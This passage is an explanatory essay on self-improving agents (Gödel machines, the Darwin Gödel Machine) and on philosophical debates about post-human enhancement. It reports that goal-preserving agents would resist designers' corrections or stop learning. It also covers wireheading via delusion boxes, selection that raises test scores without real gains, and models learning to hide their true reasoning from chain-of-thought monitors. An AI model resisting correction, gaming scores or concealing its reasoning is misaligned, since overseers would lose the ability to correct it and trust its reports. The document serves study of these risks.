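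Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every version it turns itself into will choose equally well by the original measure. A successor that would choose worse after some possible observation has a lower expected score, so the agent won't select it, and each successor reasons the same way. The theorem covers only situations the agent actually reaches, and it allows harmless changes such as code that runs faster.

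An agent therefore needs more than intelligence to keep its goals, since the hedonistic agent may be just as clever as the realistic one. To keep them, an agent has to foresee how a change would affect its behaviour and judge the result by what it values now.

The proof also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has changed itself. Suppose a machine wants to protect coral reefs, and a rich collector who can read its code offers to save ten reefs if the machine will care about stamps instead. Judged by its current goal, the machine does much better by accepting. Cases like this are probably rare in nature, but they might be common among minds that can inspect one another.

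Everitt and colleagues point out that realistic agents also cause problems. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned about human values, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove an exploration method such as Thompson sampling, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

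An agent's measure of success can also stop reflecting what happens in the world even if the measure itself never changes. The reward agent that used the delusion box to alter its observations always valued observed reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore distinguishes the reward that the world gives from the reward that the agent sees after any tampering.

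Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can avoid self-delusion by basing the utility function on the agent's model of the world rather than directly on its observations. Such a robot would want its plant to be alive. A robot with a utility function based directly on observations might only want to see green leaves, which the box could show it. The remedy requires the first robot's model to include the plant and be roughly right about it.

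A mind that valued good prediction for its own sake would have a reason to keep it as its standard of intelligence, the same reason the animal lover has to refuse the pill. But a reef-protecting machine that used prediction only as a guide to thinking well would switch to any standard that served the reef better.

### Improvement by proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that can rewrite any part of itself but has to prove first that the change is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who built mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine works like this:

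1. One part of its program deals with the world, and another part searches for proofs.
2. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and a utility function.
3. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace even the searcher.

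If the machine keeps its current program, it also keeps searching for rewrites. A proof that a rewrite is better than keeping the current program therefore also shows that it is better than waiting for anything the current search might find later. The proof must also account for later rewrites, so an early change can't allow a foolish one that the machine could have foreseen.

The utility function can take into account the time spent thinking. Suppose the machine has no food at home and the shops close in half an hour. It can easily prove that a small rewrite that gets it out of the door is better than staying at home, without proving which route to the supermarket is best. If it had a life of a hundred years, it might instead prove that spending ten of them building faster hardware would be worthwhile.

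The machine must ignore some rewrites that would help it, because it requires proof and Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. With limited time, it also misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt new tools without proof that they will help, and many of those tools work.

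The Gödel machine can change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard, much as a realistic agent would. This keeps its objective steady but doesn't guarantee that the machine will become more intelligent. Schmidhuber describes environments in which a machine gets the most reward "by becoming dumb". If the best possible life is pressing one pleasure button as fast as possible forever, the machine may delete most of its slower software, including the part that looks for proofs. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also be free to use the delusion box.

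*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that a rewrite raises utility from proving that an agent can now solve a type of problem it could not solve before. A Gödel machine that learned to do all its old work in half the time would have improved by its own measure, even though it could not solve any new types of problem.

### Improvement by test score

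According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), building a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful agents based on language models arrived. Even then, the obstacle was proving that a change would help. Nobody can prove, for example, that a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested changes by experiment instead of requiring proof.

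Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the harness, but the model inside it stays fixed. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring so far, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
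2. The parent studies the records of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop 80 times on each of two sets of tests, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, often spread over several files. Polyglot mostly requires writing a solution from scratch in a single file, using one of several languages. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

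| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with another company's model, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, moved to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, moved to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

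Most of the useful changes were practical. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace specific text, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and to take earlier attempts into account.

Two comparisons helped show where the gains came from. When the original agent wrote all the changes, instead of the improved agents, the gains soon levelled off. When the system kept only its latest version and no archive, one bad change made later progress harder. On SWE-bench, the line of descent that led to the best agent passed through two versions that scored worse than their parents, so a system that always built on its current best would have abandoned that line.

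### What a higher score shows

On Polyglot, the best evolved agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored almost the same on both. The 50 tasks had helped to decide which agent counted as the best, so the evolved agent's score on them was probably raised by some luck and by some features that happened to suit those tasks. It still scored more than twice as high as the original on the full set.

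The tests with other models and other benchmarks are better evidence of a real gain, because the agents had not been selected for success on them. The gain carried over unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent improved the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Perhaps practice with changes across many files helps with single files more than the reverse.

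All this evidence is about writing software. Zhang and colleagues assume that better coding means a better ability to improve oneself, which is reasonable for a system that improves itself by editing code. The comparison with the unchanging rewriter supports the assumption. But a better file editor doesn't help anyone judge which problems are worth solving, and the tests didn't measure whether the agents got better or worse at that. Zhang and colleagues call gains on benchmarks "necessary but insufficient" as signs of general progress.

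Selecting systems by test score can also produce one that scores higher without being better at what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a test leaves something out, such as safety, a small fault may grow from one generation to the next.

### Successors with other measures

Later systems have changed both what counts as a promising agent and how much of the system can rewrite itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the performance of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this measure as a way to approximate the original Gödel machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure for every agent is enough to reproduce what a Gödel machine does.

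Judging agents by their descendants' scores instead of their own can change which ones are chosen to breed, even if the tests are the same. Suppose one agent solves 40% of the tasks and its descendants average 38%, while another solves 30% but its descendants average 50%. If both have the same number of offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to breed from the first, whereas a system that selects agents by their descendants' scores would favour the second.

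The Darwin Gödel Machine is limited to coding because it relies on agents that are better at the test also being better at improving themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes this restriction with a hyperagent, a single program that contains both the part that does the tasks and the part that produces new versions, and can rewrite both. A hyperagent can therefore get better at improving itself while working on other kinds of task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that such systems have improved in more than one field.

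A system can have complete control over how it makes changes without controlling what counts as a good change. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents couldn't alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions might alter these rules, or that the tasks might evolve along with the agents so that no single test would define progress. Such a system would still need a rule for choosing which new tasks to keep, and that rule would then define success, as the coding tests do now.

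### What laboratories choose to measure

The measures of success that AI companies use also affect which abilities their models acquire. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. We should expect this when training depends on rewards, because a computer can check thousands of programs in an afternoon, while it may take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

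A model's abilities partly reflect what its developers could score. If good taste in research questions had been as easy to score as working code, the same training methods might have produced very different strengths. So even if models are much better at programming than at choosing research questions, that doesn't show that programming needs less intelligence or comes more naturally to a non-human mind.

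Developers' deliberate choices also shape which abilities AI systems gain. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it. The company gives this a lower priority because it considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive the development of their successors, and the automation of alignment research more urgent. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes him to mean that people can steer the growth of AI abilities and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improvement.

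A company that cared most about mathematics might have used the same methods and computers to build a model with noticeably different strengths. Each company might then think its own model more intelligent, because it would judge both models by the standard that had shaped its own.

OpenAI's reports on its own progress also rely on things it can count. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that experiments per researcher reached their highest level in mid-August since it began tracking them in January 2025. This figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how many of the experiments taught anyone anything. The company also said that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents.

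Researchers at OpenAI read the intermediate thoughts of its reasoning models to look for bad intentions. If training rewarded thoughts that looked good, a model might learn to write acceptable thoughts and leave out its real reasons. Pachocki says that OpenAI therefore tries to reward only the results and not the reasoning. He also says the method is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company often has to supervise those messages.

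### An agent's own standard and an imposed one

An agent's own standard is the one it uses to choose what to do. An imposed standard is one that someone or something else uses to reward the agent, alter it or decide whether to keep it. Where a standard comes from doesn't determine which kind it is. Ring and Orseau wrote the prediction agent's measure, but it is the agent's own because the agent uses it in every decision.

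An imposed standard can shape a mind that knows nothing about it. Evolution favoured animals that left more offspring, but a hungry fox is trying to catch a rabbit, not to have more descendants. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine would produce better coders even if no agent in its archive tried to raise its score, because the high scorers would still have more offspring.

The argument that a realistic agent would keep its goals applies only to the standard the agent itself values, which may differ from the benchmark developers use to measure it. If developers replace that benchmark, the system has no reason to object unless it has come to value high scores on the old one, in which case it might object strongly. This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to correct a system later.

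Training can turn an imposed standard into something like an agent's own. Pachocki warns that a model's thoughts may be generally well-meaning, but that enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend them toward whatever achieves the objective. He distinguishes "goal alignment", whether an AI tries to achieve the goal someone has set it, from "value alignment", whether it holds to its principles in unfamiliar situations. He wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them, so his concern is the standard a system would apply by itself.

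To find out which standard an agent has made its own, researchers would have to look at what it does when the imposed one no longer applies. Two students might have identical marks before an exam, but afterwards the one who studied only for the exam stops, while the one who likes the subject may keep reading. Similarly, researchers could convince a self-improving system that its scores would no longer affect what happened to it, then let it choose among new tests. If it kept choosing the kind of test that had once determined its survival, that would be some evidence that it had adopted the standard, though it might only be repeating a habit.

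## What post-humans would count as an improvement

A person who makes herself much more intelligent may also come to care about different things, and she would then judge the change by a standard she didn't have when she chose it. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described avoid this by refusing any change that seems bad according to their current goals. But people often outgrow their goals and are glad they did, and a post-human might do so many times.

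### Measuring from the human maximum

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a post-human capacity as one "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. He considers three broad capacities:

- Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive.
- Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, and also things like the appreciation of music and humour.
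- Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people.

Bostrom counts a being as post-human if it has just one of these at a post-human level. He would include a perfectly healthy 300-year-old woman with an ordinary memory and an ordinary job, but not Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, because her vigour declined long before she died. Roden would exclude the 300-year-old, because he defines posthumans by their separation from human society.

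The human maximum marks where the post-human range begins, but it doesn't determine what would be better within that range. Improvement is easiest to define for healthspan, where it means staying healthy for longer. Bostrom admits that cognition is harder. For example, it isn't obvious how readily a good mind should forget things. Emotion is harder still, because people with different values will disagree about which emotional character is better.

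He argues that some post-human lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming post-human. He doesn't claim that every post-human life would be good.

### What we would want if we knew enough

In his 2005 essay *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom suggests that some of our own ideals may be beyond the reach of our present biology. He had made a similar suggestion in *Human Genetic Enhancements*, where he imagined love stronger and purer than any human has felt. Bostrom uses a theory of value from the philosopher David Lewis to explain how something we can't yet conceive of could be one of our ideals. In one version of the theory, something is valuable for a person if and only if she would value it if she were perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it.

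Bostrom points out that children find it hard to see why adults care so much about romantic love. On this theory, love can already be valuable for a child because of how he would respond if he understood it. Adults may be in the same position with emotions that no human brain can produce.

It is hard to decide who counts as the perfectly acquainted person. To know what post-human music is like, a woman might need a post-human brain, which might change her taste as well as her knowledge. Her approval would then show that her new self liked the music, but not that her old self had been missing something. Lewis's own version is based on what she would *want to want*. This helps with an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't, but it helps less if the new brain changes both what she wants and what she wants to want.

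Nobody is a perfectly informed judge of whether more of a capacity is worth having, so Bostrom treats people who already have a lot of it as the best judges available. In one study he cites, about 41% of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. He also thinks gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music. He infers that gains in ability remain worth having at the top of the human range, and probably beyond it.

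This is reasonable evidence about the next step up, but much weaker about a mind a thousand steps away. Bostrom notes that some people may have become good musicians because they already cared unusually strongly about music. He also accepts that today's best judges might change their minds if they knew more.

His other argument is about the number of possibilities. He imagines a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. It would be surprising if everything valuable were in the valley. That seems right, but most of the land beyond the ridge might be desert, and the tribe would have to choose a direction.

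### When more capacity is worth less

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should be much more reluctant to become post-human. In his 2010 book *Humanity's End*, he defends what he calls species relativism, which Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* as the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that range, for example to an intellect far greater than Einstein's.

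Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) compares two ways of valuing an enhancement. On the objective ideal, a greater capacity is always worth more to the person who has it, though each addition may be worth less than the last. On the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards, the value can rise and then fall as the capacity grows. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) gives the example of 100 extra IQ points improving someone's life and 500 making it worse.

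Agar's explanation uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between external and internal goods. A chess player's prize money is an external good, since she could have got it some other way. The pleasure of working out a plan is internal to playing chess. A critical review of Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of a brain chip with the powers of Deep Blue. The chip would help its owner win, but she would miss the experience of developing her talent over many years.

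Agar also thinks we value some achievements because we can partly imagine doing them ourselves. According to *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"* (McBain, 2014), anyone who has kicked a ball can get a taste of what Lionel Messi experiences. Nobody could imagine being a robotic super-Messi in this way, so we would care less about its goals, even if it scored many more.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and Bostrom both reply that if post-humans found our problems too easy, they could look for harder ones. They might also keep the old pleasures, since someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. Philosophical Disquisitions adds that the objective ideal can include internal goods. If post-human games had richer internal goods than chess, the value of more capacity might keep rising even when those goods were counted.

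But Agar doesn't deny that post-human lives could be good for post-humans. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he says that there is nothing objectively inferior about being a post-human or a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it wrong for him to become either. So he and Bostrom could agree about how much a post-human enjoyed her life and still disagree about whether a present-day person had reason to want that life.

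Blackford doubts that human standards favour staying human as much as Agar thinks. People differ a lot in what they value, and many resent the limits on their health and abilities. If Blackford is right, a person could judge entirely by human standards and still decide to become post-human.

### Choosing a change that alters the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, argues that we can't properly assess some changes in advance. Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach us what something is like when we couldn't learn it any other way. Others change what we care about. Having a first child may do both.

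In one of Paul's examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it, and they tell you that it's wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. But the change itself may have made them like being vampires.

The usual method for scoring actions needs a value for each outcome, but a human who has never been a vampire doesn't know what value to put on being one. Even if she could find out, she would have two values to choose from. She might rate her present life at 6 out of 10 and a vampire's life at 2 because she likes sunshine, but after becoming a vampire she might rate a vampire's life at 9. She should become a vampire only if the 9 counts, and the method has no rule for choosing between the two ratings.

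Paul suggests that people can base the choice partly on whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like. That gives a curious person a reason to go ahead, but it doesn't show that the result would be an improvement. The first post-human also couldn't consult surveys of people who had already made the change. Such surveys can help with choices like parenthood, though respondents mostly judge by the standards they hold afterward.

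Agar discusses a similar kind of change. In McBain's account, a transformative change alters someone's mind or body in a way that causes and justifies a large shift in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs and achievements. Some of these changes are "rationally irreversible", meaning she may afterwards be unable to see that she made a mistake. Agar's example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which people taken over by aliens keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition, and think life is much better.

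Post-humans' satisfaction with having changed is poor evidence that they are better off. However, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that segregationists in the American South also thought that change threatened their most basic values. Someone who is glad to have changed may have been right to do so, and the people who still hold her old values may be mistaken.

### A series of approved upgrades

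Someone might hope to avoid these problems by improving gradually. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) proposes that people make only moderate enhancements, get used to them, and then make more. After many generations the result might be radical by our standards, though no step would have seemed radical to the people taking it.

But each step in a series can look like an improvement even when the series leads somewhere the original person would reject. Nora, for example, starts with 10 points of mathematical insight and 10 points of feeling for novels, and she values a point of feeling three times as much as a point of insight. Each upgrade increases her insight, reduces her feeling for novels and makes her care relatively more about insight. Before each upgrade, she compares her present self with the next version by her current standard.

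| Version of Nora | Insight | Feeling | Her standard | Her score for herself | Her score for the next version | Original Nora's score for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | insight + 3 × feeling | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| After one upgrade | 16 | 9 | insight + feeling | 25 | 26 | 43 |
| After two upgrades | 20 | 6 | 3 × insight + feeling | 66 | 68 | 38 |
| After three upgrades | 22 | 2 | 5 × insight + feeling | 112 | none | 28 |

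Each Nora thinks the next version would be better, and the last one thinks every upgrade was worthwhile. But the original Nora would give the last version only 28 points, compared with the 40 she gives herself. By her standard, the upgrades help at first and then do harm, as they would under Agar's anthropocentric ideal.

This couldn't happen if Nora's standard stayed the same and she measured accurately. Each upgrade she accepted would raise the same score, so the last version would score higher than the first. It also couldn't happen if she lost nothing she originally valued through the upgrades.

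This also happens only if Nora looks just one step ahead. If she knew that the first upgrade would lead to the other two, she would compare 40 with 28 and refuse it. Better still, she could take the first upgrade and arrange beforehand to stop there, which would give her 43. That might be difficult, because after the upgrade she would want to break the arrangement.

Poor measurement could have a similar effect even if the standard stayed the same. If each of a hundred upgrades removed too little feeling for Nora to notice, she might approve them all and end up with no feeling left.

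Bostrom lists conditions that would help someone remain the same person through such changes. The upgrades should be gradual and freely chosen, and they should fit her life story. She should keep her existing abilities and still be able to use them. She should also keep her memories and many of her relationships and basic desires.

Nora loses an ability, so she fails one of these conditions. But an upgrade could preserve her ability to enjoy Jane Austen and remove only her desire to. Keeping "many" desires at each step also doesn't guarantee keeping many in the end. If each upgrade preserved 90% of her remaining original desires, only about 12% would be left after twenty upgrades.

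In Bostrom's story of someone becoming post-human, the early upgrades lead her to play in a jazz band instead of watching television. She also stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends, and finds new friends who talk about more serious things. Bostrom says her life has improved by any reasonable criteria. Her old friends might reasonably disagree, and before the upgrades she might have too.

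### Judging by the first standard, the last or a shared one

Blackford finds it plausible that we can only choose by our present desires and values. By this rule, the original Nora would want to stop after one upgrade. But we don't treat children this way. Agar says parents shouldn't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, because the children's adult selves will be better informed and would probably object.

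Agar answers that most children want to grow up, so their future selves' judgement has authority over their choices. He says the same would be true of adults who expected radical enhancement, but an adult who didn't expect it could ignore an imaginary post-human who considered her marriage worthless. This makes sense for people whose future is settled. It doesn't help someone still deciding whether to be enhanced, because her decision determines whether the post-human's judgement has authority.

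Blackford softens the rule by pointing out that our present values usually include some openness to changing them. Someone who takes up opera may hope her taste will develop in ways she can't predict. He thinks this openness often suffices for ordinary choices, but not for radical enhancement, which is so drastic and unfamiliar that he recommends moving in small steps.

An advantage of judging by the last Nora's standard is that she knows what all the stages were like. But a different series of upgrades might have strengthened her feeling for novels and dulled her mathematics, and the last Nora in that series might be just as satisfied. If both approved, their approval wouldn't help the original Nora choose between the two series. There may also be no last stage, if each version makes another.

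Agar's comparison with dementia shows another problem with relying on later approval. He points out that we should resist dementia even when it comes on gradually. A person in its later stages might be content, but few of us would treat this as evidence that the illness had improved her life.

A third rule would allow only changes that every version approves. All four Noras approve of the first upgrade, but the original objects to the second, so this rule would also stop her after the first. In other cases it would be more cautious than judging by the first standard alone, since any version could veto a change. If the versions included toddlers, the rule would prevent most people from growing up. Nora would also have to predict her later standards to apply the rule.

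Minds at all stages might share only a few basic standards. At nearly every stage, they might favour staying alive and having accurate beliefs, which would rule out some disasters but leave most choices open. Blackford doubts that even present-day humans share many values beyond a minimum that includes security and love of their families.

Some people look for a standard that doesn't depend on any stage's preferences. Ted Chu, whom Blackford discusses, argues that humanity should serve cosmic evolution by creating new kinds of beings far beyond us. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this goal if it doesn't serve, even indirectly, a value they already hold. A moral realist might answer that some things are worth wanting whether or not we want them, but each Nora would still have to use the mind she had to work out what those things were.

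Brennan's practical solution is to leave long pauses between upgrades, let each generation decide whether to continue, and make some of the changes before birth or in infancy, so that they don't overturn an adult's values. Pauses would help people discover side effects, but after her first upgrade Nora could think about the second for thirty years and still want it. The original standard would stay in the discussion only if somebody still held it, perhaps the people who had declined the upgrades.

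Brennan accepts that later generations might lose their connection with us. We care more about the history of *Homo sapiens* than about that of *Homo erectus*, and post-humans might likewise care more about their own history than about ours. He thinks we can accept this loss in exchange for progress, and that people could stop if they found evidence that they were making humanity worse off. But what counted as worse would depend on which generation was judging.

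### Lem's *Golem XIV*

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote perhaps the fullest fictional treatment of a mind that directs its own growth. His *Golem XIV*, published in full in 1981, consists mainly of lectures by a supercomputer, with commentary by fictional human writers. The American military builds Golem to plan strategy, but it loses interest in war, prefers philosophy, and ends up lecturing to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

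In its first lecture, Golem says that evolution works to pass on the genetic code and that living things are only its carriers. It says people will eventually have to choose between remaining as nature made them and giving up their humanity to become more intelligent. A later lecture is about Golem itself and the levels of mind above its own. Zones of silence separate these levels. To cross one, a mind has to reorganise itself, not just get bigger, and it can't know beforehand what it will become. It may reach a higher level, get stuck in a dead end or destroy itself.

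Another machine, Honest Annie, is already above Golem and doesn't talk to people. At the end of the book Golem goes silent too, and the people who worked with it don't know whether it has reached another level or perished in the attempt.

Lem's story assumes that one mind can be plainly higher than another, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would question if each mind was better at different things. It also assumes that lower minds can't understand higher ones, which Deutsch denies. Golem remains curious enough to want to keep climbing. If crossing a zone could change this too, the new mind might see no point in going further, and might regard Golem's ambition as a youthful mistake.

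None of this is evidence that such levels exist. The story is useful because Golem has to choose with less information than Nora. We can write down the standard she will have after three upgrades, but Golem can't find out how it will judge things after it crosses a zone. Annie might know, but Golem would have to interpret her answer with the mind it has now.

The people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology can't tell from Golem's silence whether it succeeded. Even if Golem spoke again and called the change a great improvement, they would have to decide how much to trust that judgment, because the change would have produced the mind making it.
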